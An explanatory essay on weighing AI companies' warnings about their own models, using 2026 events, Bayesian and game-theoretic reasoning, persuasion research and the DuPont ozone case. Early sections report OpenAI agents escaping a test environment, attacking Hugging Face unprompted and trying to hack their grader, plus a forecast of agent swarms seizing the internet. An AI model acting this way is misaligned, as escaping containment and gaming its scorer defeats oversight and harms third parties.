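# Judging AI companies' warnings about their own models: commercial motives and real risk

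## What do AI companies say about the dangers of their own models?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems regularly warn the public about the dangers of these systems. The two most prominent are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their warnings cover hacking, biological weapons, economic disruption, and even the possibility that people lose control of an AI system altogether. A company's statement that its own model can, or soon could, cause serious harm is a *risk claim*. The company is also an *interested source*, a speaker who gains or loses depending on whether the listener believes the claim. How far to trust such a source became a national political issue in the United States in September 2026.

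### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence. He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

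Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), then replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ..." (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger called the risk from current models low.

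Coxon objected to Anthropic's reasoning. He wrote that its people understand the stakes but race to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. The company had used much the same reasoning in February, when it changed its *safety framework*, the published rules that tie a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, and argued that pausing alone would leave the industry to less cautious rivals.

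On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay whose central demand was that AI companies "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of their models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's software agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

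He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify them.

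An *independent evaluator* is a body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety work. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit, as an example. Under his plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He said pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Within hours, two competitors backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at his company in recent weeks and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right", which Brewster (2026) used as a title.

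The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* reports that President Donald Trump first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. On Monday 14 September he then posted that AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that only China was happy about. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) also reports that he asked, about the executives, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had already blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest wave of alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to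 the growing threat from open-source AI.

On 27 September, Associated Press reporter Garance Burke pointed to two possible motives for the warnings: political goals before the midterm elections, and the money that the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). A *listing* lets the public buy and sell a company's shares for the first time, and what buyers will pay depends on what they expect the company to earn. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Earlier that month, OpenAI had also said that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which counts somewhat against the idea that it timed its warnings for a share sale.

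At the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

### The second essay

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and disclosed that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, by Amodei's account, the company wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment work. He said no security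 incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Unlike most of what the executives offered in September, the delay is an action. But Amodei is the source for both its length and its purpose, and it is hard to judge how much a six-week delay means without knowing how ready the company was to start.

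The rest of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly proposes legislation and partly defends Anthropic's strategy. Amodei starts from the premise that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people ...", and he thinks the right choices can make them very small. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", and he says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely and considers the danger graver than Amodei does, was only partly persuaded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not. He also complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without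 arguing for it.

In January, Amodei had already circulated a 38-page essay that, according to the summary in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), warned of a "real danger" of damage on the scale of civilisation. At the end of July he joined more than 1,000 people in the technology industry in asking Washington to support a coordinated slowdown. His September essay therefore continued earlier warnings, although it appeared four days after an embarrassing resignation that may well have affected its timing and certainly enlarged its audience.

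### Four claims in one sentence

A warning of this kind usually contains four claims: what the model can do, what harm could follow, what future models will do, and what governments should do. One sentence in Amodei's first essay touches on all four. He worried that, given how fast capabilities were rising, within 6–12 months "such a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire ..." with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails".

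"Such a swarm" refers to something that happened in July. This is the *capability claim*, the part of a risk claim about what a model can do, which a test can check. For the Hugging Face attack, the evidence is a record of what the agents did, and METR published an investigation in August. For an ordinary model release, a reader would start with the *system card*, the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and risks, and then look for tests run by an independent evaluator.

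Tests of a model cannot establish the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, because it depends on how many machines a botnet could control, how quickly defenders could clean them, and what hospitals, banks and power companies would lose in the meantime. Security engineers and insurers know more about these questions than AI researchers do. Amodei conceded that in the July incident no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He reached the catastrophic scenario by imagining a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment, and he said this step was his opinion.

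The 6–12 months are a forecast, so trends in measured capability and the forecaster's record are both relevant to judging it. The forecast períod ends between March and September 2027, and these dates make it more useful than most warnings about the future. It will still be hard to score, because Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, and the absence of a takeover in 2027 would not refute that. To refute it, someone would have to show, perhaps on a sealed-off network, that the models of that date cannot do it.

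The debate over guardrails is about whether a given rule would work, what its drawbacks would be and what rivals would do in the meantime. Amodei believes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, while Trump believes that any slowdown squanders the American lead over China. Even a complete and undisputed record of the July attack would not settle that disagreement.

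Confidence in the first claim therefore does not carry over to the others, and the probability that all three are true is lower than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 95% sure the agents did in July what Amodei described. If they did, she gives his forecast even odds, and if the forecast is also right, she gives his damage estimate even odds. Her probability for all three should then be 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 24%. A reader who accepts the warning as a whole has probably not done this calculation. Doubting the damage estimate is also no reason to dismiss the July attack.

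### Is the speaker sincere, is the claim true, does the policy follow?

People arguing about the September warnings switched between these three questions, often within a single post. Coxon's denial that he was staging a marketing stunt answers only the first. Hubinger's reply is also good evidence on the first, since a company's publicists would be unlikely to announce that the company has no plan. It is much weaker evidence on the second, because his 10% is, as Stanciuc notes, a personal estimate, and a sincere person can be badly wrong about the odds of something that has never happened.

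The talk of a "psyop" is also about sincerity. Sceptics found that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts went up. *I Agree With Jacob*, a pseudonymous blog post (paddo, 2026), attributes this to an ordinary press embargo. If it was something more organised, that would help explain how the message spread so far, but it would not settle whether a swarm of agents could seize the internet.

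Trump's posts mix the first two questions, whether the warnings are true and why the companies give them. By calling the claim a "hoax", he judges it false. When he asks about industry leaders courting bankruptcy, he is questioning their motives and assuming that regulation would ruin them. The Associated Press had supposed that the companies stood to gain. Both views cast doubt on the warnings, but they rest on opposite assumptions about the companies' interests.

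People who accept the danger still disagree about policy. Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he had ruled out a halt the day before. Coxon had written that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and was willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he rejected Amodei's conclusion because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and because he did not want the AI industry to police itself.

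### Three suspicions

Critics who doubt the companies' motives usually make one of three arguments. The oldest is that the warnings help sell the product. Fortune wrote that sceptics have seen talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make the companies' products seem all-powerful. Customers and investors may well pay more for a system that sounds powerful enough to be feared.

Others suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to serve itself rather than the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be setting the terms for their own safety protocols in an unregulated market. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic's work on risk had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

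The last suspicion is that talk of distant dangers distracts from present ones. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the conversation had once again turned to existential risk and away from safety problems that exist today. She gave the example of military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people". Burke's list of neglected subjects also included data centres' effect on the environment, mass surveillance and the uncontrolled hacking incidents. The hacking incidents are an odd inclusion, because Amodei had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down.

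## Does a motive to warn count against the warning?

If the critics are right that a company earns more when people believe its model is dangerous, a listener has some reason to trust the company less. How much less depends on how well the company supports its warning and how often it would have said the same about a harmless model.

### Explaining a belief and refuting it

The *genetic fallacy* is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. A claim can come from a sales department and still be true. Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* treats the fallacious ad hominem, an attack on the speaker in place of an answer to the argument, as one kind of genetic fallacy. An attack on the speaker's circumstances, such as a job or wealth, is a *circumstantial ad hominem*. Palomar College's teaching page *Ad Hominem* gives the example of someone who is unconvinced by the case for a larger military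 budget because the person making it works in a munitions factory.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton used the term more narrowly. His book *Ad Hominem Arguments* lists the charge of bias as a separate type. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010), he describes a circumstantial ad hominem as an argument from a conflict between what people say and what they do. Its premises are that a speaker argues for a conclusion, that the speaker's own conduct shows a commitment to the opposite, and that this conflict casts doubt on the speaker's sincerity. The critic then infers that the speaker's argument is less plausible, or worthless. In Walton's standard example, a parent tells a child not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy, and the child answers that the parent smokes too.

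Both types are common in the debate about AI. "They call it dangerous because danger sells" is a charge of bias. "If they really believed it could kill everyone, they would stop building it" has the same form as the child's reply.

Walton pairs his scheme with critical questions for testing whether such an attack succeeds. One is whether the speaker can explain the conflict. The parent might say that she has tried to quit and that nicotine is addictive, which if anything supports her advice. Anthropic's explanation is that less cautious companies would take the lead if it stopped. This could be true, but it is also convenient for the company to believe. Walton also asks whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility, and whether the critic concludes that she is less credible or that her claim is false. The child can reasonably wonder whether the parent means what she says, but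 would be wrong to conclude from her smoking that cigarettes are harmless.

Another philosopher, David Hitchcock, agrees that it would be a mistake to treat bias as proof that a position is wrong, but he argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that people hardly ever make it. One of his cases is a 2005 talk on climate change. The speaker showed a slide stating that people with much to lose from a change of policy were behind almost all criticism of climate predictions. Hitchcock later suggested to him that such a remark usually serves as a warning to examine the critics' arguments carefully, and the speaker replied, "Exactly!" On this view, pointing out a motive is legitimate because it helps the audience see which arguments to check more carefully.

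He may underestimate how often people do so. When Trump called the danger from AI a hoax and alleged a conspiracy in the same post, he was not asking readers to examine the evidence carefully.

The writer C. S. Lewis thought this mistake was almost everywhere. In a 1940s essay collected in *God in the Dock*, he named it *Bulverism* after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the error came about. Lewis objected that such an explanation is only worth giving once someone has shown that there is an error.

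Lewis also pointed out that people on every side of a dispute can have motives for their beliefs. Capitalists have an obvious motive for believing in capitalism and Communists for believing in Communism, so the existence of a motive cannot decide between them. Anthropic may gain from alarm about AI, but a venture capitalist such as David Sacks may gain from calm, and so may companies that want to build data centres without new rules. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, the claim that AI is dangerous and the claim that it is safe would both be false.

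### Argument and testimony

To show how motives should enter a discussion, Lewis imagined that he had done his accounts and concluded that he had a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspected him of wishful thinking would have to check his arithmetic to find out. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

This works because the other person can see the figures. Suppose instead that Lewis asks for a loan based on accounts he keeps in a locked drawer. The lender cannot check the sum, and Lewis's wish to seem rich is one of the few relevant things the lender knows. Lewis's claim that one "can never come to any conclusion" about the balance by examining his psychology is too strong when his word is the only evidence.

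A motive to warn weakens testimony, because listeners who take a speaker's word are relying on the speaker's honesty and judgement. Judges have to withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, as Palomar College notes, for a similar reason, since the parties have to take a judge's impartiality largely on trust. But a motive doesn't weaken an argument whose premises and reasoning listeners can check for themselves, just as a prize for proving a theorem doesn't disqualify a mathematician from proving it.

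Many risk claims combine testimony and argument. For example, a company might report that its new model broke into seven of ten simulated office networks, and argue that it could break into ordinary firms because their networks are similar. If only the company's staff saw the tests, the seven successes are testimony. Readers also have to trust the company about anything it may have left out, such as how many attempts the model needed, whether anyone gave it hints, and whether it failed to break into other networks that the company didn't report.

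The claim that the networks are realistic is easier to check, if the company describes them in enough detail. The last step is an argument, which a security engineer could reject while accepting all seven successes, because real firms have staff who notice intruders and simulated firms may not. The company's motive is a reason to doubt the reported results, and perhaps the description of the networks, but it doesn't affect whether success without defenders implies success against them.

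Amodei's September essay divides in much the same way. Readers don't have to take his word for the July attack, and anyone with the right knowledge can criticise his reasoning from that attack to a swarm that takes over the internet. Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction is close to pure testimony, and readers learn from it mainly what a well-placed person believes.

A motive can still matter when a speaker offers only checkable arguments, because interested speakers choose which arguments to make. Every argument in a lawyer's brief may be sound and the client may still deserve to lose because of facts the brief leaves out. A motive is therefore a good reason to look for what the other side would have said. Some arguments can also be checked only by people with the right expertise. A reader who knows nothing about computer security, for example, cannot assess an argument about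 a flaw in an operating system. For her the argument is testimony, and she needs to find a competent person, preferably one with no stake, who has checked it.

The philosopher Audrey Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader who has just heard that Anthropic was about to sell shares may find its reasoning weaker without being able to say which step is weak. It may help to imagine the same argument coming from a university.

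### How large should the discount be?

Testimony from a source with a stake in being believed deserves some belief, but not full belief, and probability theory can help work out more exactly how much. Hahn, Harris and Corner observe in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that traditional methods of evaluating arguments offer no way to account for a source's reliability. The Bayesian approach, which treats belief as a probability that changes with each new piece of evidence, can take it into account.

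The important quantity is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on the claim by this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous (the numbers here are invented). This is her *prior*, her belief before hearing from the company. Out of 100 such models, she would expect 30 to be dangerous and 70 to be safe.

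Suppose a candid company warns about 90% of dangerous models and, through honest error, about 10% of safe ones. If 30 of 100 models are dangerous, it issues 27 correct warnings and 7 false ones. A warning should therefore raise the estimated probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 79% (27 out of 34). The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 10, or 9.

Now suppose that alarm is profitable, so the company warns about 60% of safe models. It still issues 27 correct warnings, but it now issues 42 false ones too. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.5, and a warning raises her belief only to about 39%. If the company warns about every model, a warning is no evidence of danger, and her belief stays at 30%.

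| How the company behaves | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% |
| Warns about everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | 30% |
| Warns mostly about safe models | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 15% |

In the first three rows, a stronger motive moves the listener's belief back towards her prior, but never below it. A company's profit from alarm cannot justify concluding that the danger is small, though people often draw that conclusion. Someone who thinks the danger is small after discounting the warning entirely must have thought so beforehand, and needs a reason other than the motive.

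A warning should lower belief in the danger below the prior only if warnings are more likely when the danger is absent, as in the last row. This could happen if companies with dangerous models had more to hide. Suppose one laboratory has a model that can break into banks, and it usually keeps quiet because it expects the government to block the release if anyone finds out. A second laboratory has fallen behind with a mediocre model, and it talks about danger to persuade investors that it is still competitive. If most warnings came from laboratories like the second one, a warning would be mild evidence of safety. Some AI companies may behave like this. But a critic who treats warnings as evidence of safety has to argue that companies with dangerous models warn less than the others do, which is a much stronger claim than that companies like publicity.

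#### Silence

The same company's silence is also evidence. The company that profits from alarm stays silent about 3 of the 30 dangerous models and 28 of the 70 safe ones. If it releases a model without a warning, the listener's belief that the model is dangerous should fall from 30% to about 10%, a bigger change than the rise from 30% to 39% after a warning. The company had a reason to raise the alarm and did not, which suggests that it had little evidence of danger.

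So it is worth noticing when a company that often warns says that a particular model is not dangerous. Hubinger did something like this in September when he called the risk from current models low. But a company may gain from alarm about AI in general and lose from alarm about a product it is currently selling, in which case its silence about that product would mean much less.

#### When the motive is uncertain

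In practice, a listener will not know which kind of company she is dealing with. Suppose she thinks the company is equally likely to be candid or to profit from alarm. After a warning, her belief should be about 52%, lower than the 59% midpoint between 79% and 39%. Companies that profit from alarm issue more warnings, so hearing one raises the chance that this is such a company from 50% to about 67%.

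These calculations don't assume that anyone is lying. A company might warn about 60% of safe models because its staff sincerely overestimate the danger, perhaps because people who worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs there. Its false warnings would be as frequent as a cynical company's, so the listener should again end at 39%. Proof that a company is sincere therefore helps her only if sincere companies give fewer false alarms.

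#### Adding an outside test

Suppose an independent evaluator now tests the model, using a test that is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8, so it should raise the listener's estimate from 39%, where it stood after the interested company's warning, to about 84%. A negative result should instead lower it to about 13%.

Most of the increase in her estimate comes from the test. If the company had said nothing, and she had learned nothing from its silence, a positive test would have raised her estimate from 30% to 77%. The warning adds only another 7 points. Once there is a good outside test, strong disagreement about the company's motives should cause little disagreement about the model.

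This assumes that the test is separate evidence. If the evaluator reruns the company's own tests on the company's own computers, any mistake in those tests will affect both results. If the company can decide which results the evaluator publishes, a positive result is partly another statement by the company. In either case the ratio would be lower than 8.

### What cheap talk can convey

The 60% in these examples is an assumption about what a company would do. Economists have tried to work out such behaviour from the interests of the people involved. They call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk from an interested source can still carry information, though only in a vague form, and that it gets vaguer as the two sides' interests move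 apart.

In their model, a sender who knows something advises a receiver who has to act. The textbook version fits a company that advises a government. The danger of an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows this number. The government chooses a level of precaution and wants it to match the danger. The company wants the level to exceed the danger by a fixed amount, the *bias*, perhaps because strict rules hurt its rivals. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level it wants and the level it gets.

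With a bias of 0.1, the company can't credibly report the exact danger of its model. If the government believed every report, a company whose model had a danger of 0.5 would report 0.6 to get the precautions it wanted. The government would expect this and subtract 0.1, the company would respond by adding 0.2, and the adjustments would never settle.

Two vague messages can still be credible. For example, the company could say "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the government hears "low", it guesses the middle of the range from 0 to 0.3 and sets precautions at 0.15. If it hears "high", it sets them at 0.65. A company whose model has a danger of exactly 0.3 wants precautions of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both levels, so it does not care which word it uses. A company with a slightly safer model prefers 0.15 and truthfully says "low", while one with a slightly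 more dangerous model prefers 0.65 and truthfully says "high".

A third message would not fit. For the company to be indifferent at every boundary, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges with lengths of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale. Three ranges would need lengths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than 1. With a bias of 0.25, the upper range would have to be longer than the lower one by the whole length of the scale, which leaves no room for "low". At this bias or any larger one, no message carries any information.

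At a bias of 0.1, the two words still reduce the government's average loss by about 63% compared with hearing nothing. "Low" narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while "high" leaves a range 0.7 wide. As with silence in the earlier example, the company that wants people to worry is more informative when it reassures them. It also has no way to tell the government that its model has a danger of 0.95, because a company at 0.35 would use the same word.

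The company suffers from this too. With only two words available, its average loss is about 0.04. If it could bind itself to report the exact number, precautions would always be 0.1 below what it wanted, and its average loss would fall to about 0.01. A company that expects to have something serious to report one day therefore has a selfish reason to let outsiders check its statements now.

Communication can always fail entirely, too. If the government ignores whatever the company says, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the government is right to ignore them. Some of the public may already ignore what AI companies say.

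The model takes for granted that the company knows the true danger and that everyone knows the company's bias. AI companies do not know how dangerous their future models will be, and the public disagrees about whether they gain from strict rules at all. Talk is also not always completely cheap. Navin Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studied speakers who pay some price for lying, and found that their messages can be more informative than cheap talk. A company that sells shares to the public is in roughly this position, since investors can sue over false statements. (An act that would be too expensive for a company that did not believe its own warning, which economists call a costly signal, can convey more still.)

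### When the company can show its evidence

Kartik contrasts cheap talk with a line of work that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981. They considered speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. This change makes a strong motive helpful to the listener.

Suppose that every company wants to appear dangerous, and that each has evidence of danger whose strength lies between 0 and 1. At first, people assume that a company which discloses nothing has evidence of average strength, 0.5. Every company with stronger evidence than that will disclose it. The evidence that remains undisclosed now averages 0.25, and people adjust their assumption. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 then have a reason to disclose theirs too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only companies with no evidence stay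 silent. The wish to appear dangerous therefore leads companies to disclose their evidence, and people can assume that a company which discloses nothing has none.

It is therefore often reasonable to demand that a company publish its evidence or be assumed to have none. The demand works if publishing has no drawbacks and everyone knows that the company has the evidence. But publishing evidence that an AI model is dangerous often does have drawbacks. The best proof that a model can attack a widely used program is a working attack on that program, and publishing it before a fix is available would help criminals. The best proof that a model can help make a biological weapon might be the recipe. Companies with the strongest evidence can therefore have the most reason to withhold it.

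Unravelling then stops early. Suppose half of all warnings rest on strong evidence and half on weak evidence, and companies with weak evidence never publish it. If companies with strong evidence always published, all unpublished evidence would be weak. But if security forces them to withhold strong evidence 60% of the time, then 80 out of 100 warnings would have unpublished evidence, strong in 30 cases and weak in 50. Unpublished evidence would therefore have about a 38% chance of being strong. A listener could no longer assume that it was weak, but she couldn't take a company's appeal to security as proof that it was strong either, because a company with weak evidence would like to give the same reason.

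The company can recover part of the benefit by showing the file in confidence to an independent evaluator, a government agency or the people who maintain the vulnerable software, who can then report whether it supports the warning. Readers would then be trusting somebody with less at stake than the company. For software flaws, the reason for secrecy is also temporary. Once a repair has reached most users, the company can usually publish the details, and it should lose credibility if it still refuses. There is no similar point at which a recipe for a pathogen becomes safe to publish, so public warnings about biological weapons are likely to remain harder to verify than warnings about hacking.

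### Do listeners reason this way?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people give a source about as much weight as Bayes's rule would. In *Because Hitler Did It!*, Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Koed Madsen (2012) studied the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. Bayes's rule assigns this apparent fallacy a definite strength, which depends on how much more often Hitler favoured bad policies than good ones. In two of the three experiments, participants estimated the relevant probabilities, and the researchers calculated from these how convincing the argument ought to be. In the third, the researchers supplied the frequencies. Participants' ratings were close to the calculated values in all three experiments, and the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit them.

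This tests guilt by association more than financial motives. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* is closer to the case of a company with something to sell, because it measured how much attacks on a speaker change people's belief in the speaker's claims. Participants responded strongly to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, a pattern the researchers described with a Bayesian model. The results did not fit a theory of argument that judges such attacks by whether they break the rules of a fair discussion.

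So people seem to be reasonably good at this when they have the relevant facts, but they lack those facts about AI companies. Someone who believes that a company would warn about 85% of its safe models and 90% of its dangerous ones will reason correctly that its warnings are nearly worthless, but that conclusion will be wrong if the company would actually warn about only 10% of its safe models.

#### Statements against interest

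A *statement against interest* is one that harms the person who makes it if people believe it. American courts normally exclude second-hand reports of what an absent person said, but they admit some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. The calculation above shows why this is sensible. Suppose that a company loses money when it alarms people, and so warns about only 40% of dangerous models and 2% of safe ones. It will say nothing about most of its dangerous models, but when it does warn, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the listener should raise the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 90%. Its warnings therefore deserve more belief than the candid company's.

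Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, tested whether audiences respond this way. Participants read a newspaper interview in which either a convicted criminal or a respected public official discussed the powers of the courts. When the criminal argued for weaker courts, readers moved slightly in the opposite direction. When he argued for stronger courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. The experiment has become a standard example in teaching, and Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses it to show that people trust a speaker who seems to have nothing to gain.

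The criminal's reputation was equally bad in both cases, so readers were evidently judging more than his character. They seem to have considered what they would expect a man like him to say.

In *Causal Inferences about Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) had students read a political speech that attacked a company for polluting a river, and varied what the students knew about the speaker's background and audience. The speech was more persuasive and seemed less biased when the students thought the speaker had ties to business or was addressing the company's supporters than when they thought he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists.

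These two variations correspond to what the researchers called *knowledge bias*, in which a speaker's background distorts what he believes, and *reporting bias*, in which pressure from an audience distorts what he is willing to say. Critics of AI companies mostly allege reporting bias, as when they describe a warning as marketing. Knowledge bias is harder to rule out in a case like Coxon's, because someone who has spent three years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe might come to expect one too, whether or not it is likely. The opposite distortion is just as possible, since people paid to build something have a reason to believe they can make it safe.

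Both experiments measured persuasion, and a speaker who understands the effect can exploit it. A company might admit to a small fault to make people believe a larger and more profitable claim. Listeners also have to know the speaker's interests. Everybody knows what a criminal wants from the courts, but people disagree about what AI companies want. The same warning might worry an insurer and impress an investor. If Trump, who calls the warnings a hoax, is right that regulation could bankrupt the companies, then their calls for it go against their own interests, which is a reason to believe the warnings.

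## What happened when a real danger suited other industries?

Companies have profited from public alarm before, and sometimes the alarm was justified. The economist Bruce Yandle described how this happens in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He had joined a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators economics. To his surprise, companies did not always oppose costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in abolishing them.

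His example is laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too, because the laws shut down their competitors for a day. The theory explains how a rule gets enough support to pass. It doesn't show whether alcohol is harmful, since the bootleggers profit either way.

The two groups don't want quite the same thing, though. A bootlegger wants a ban on Sunday sales, but he would be ruined if the Baptists persuaded everyone to stop drinking. So which version of a rule a company supports can reveal more about its motives than whether it supports one.

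### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap chemicals of low toxicity that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont owned more than half of US production capacity and almost a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

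According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. Consumers turned against CFC aerosols anyway, and the US government then banned them. American producers had too many factories as a result, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation.

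Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent some $70 million looking for substitutes for CFCs in the late 1970s. It gave up around 1980, when the threat of further regulation receded. Soon afterwards, the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10% to 2–4%.

Then British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and events moved quickly:

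- **June 1986:** Two DuPont scientists begin a review of the evidence. They conclude that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario.
- **September 1986:** DuPont publicly supports international limits.
- **September 1987:** Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, which requires a 50% cut in CFCs by 2000.
- **4 March 1988:** DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, writes to US senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". Greenpeace's hostile history, *Du Pont*, quotes the letter.
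- **Later in March 1988:** A scientific panel reports that ozone over the northern hemisphere has already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Within a week or so, DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs altogether.

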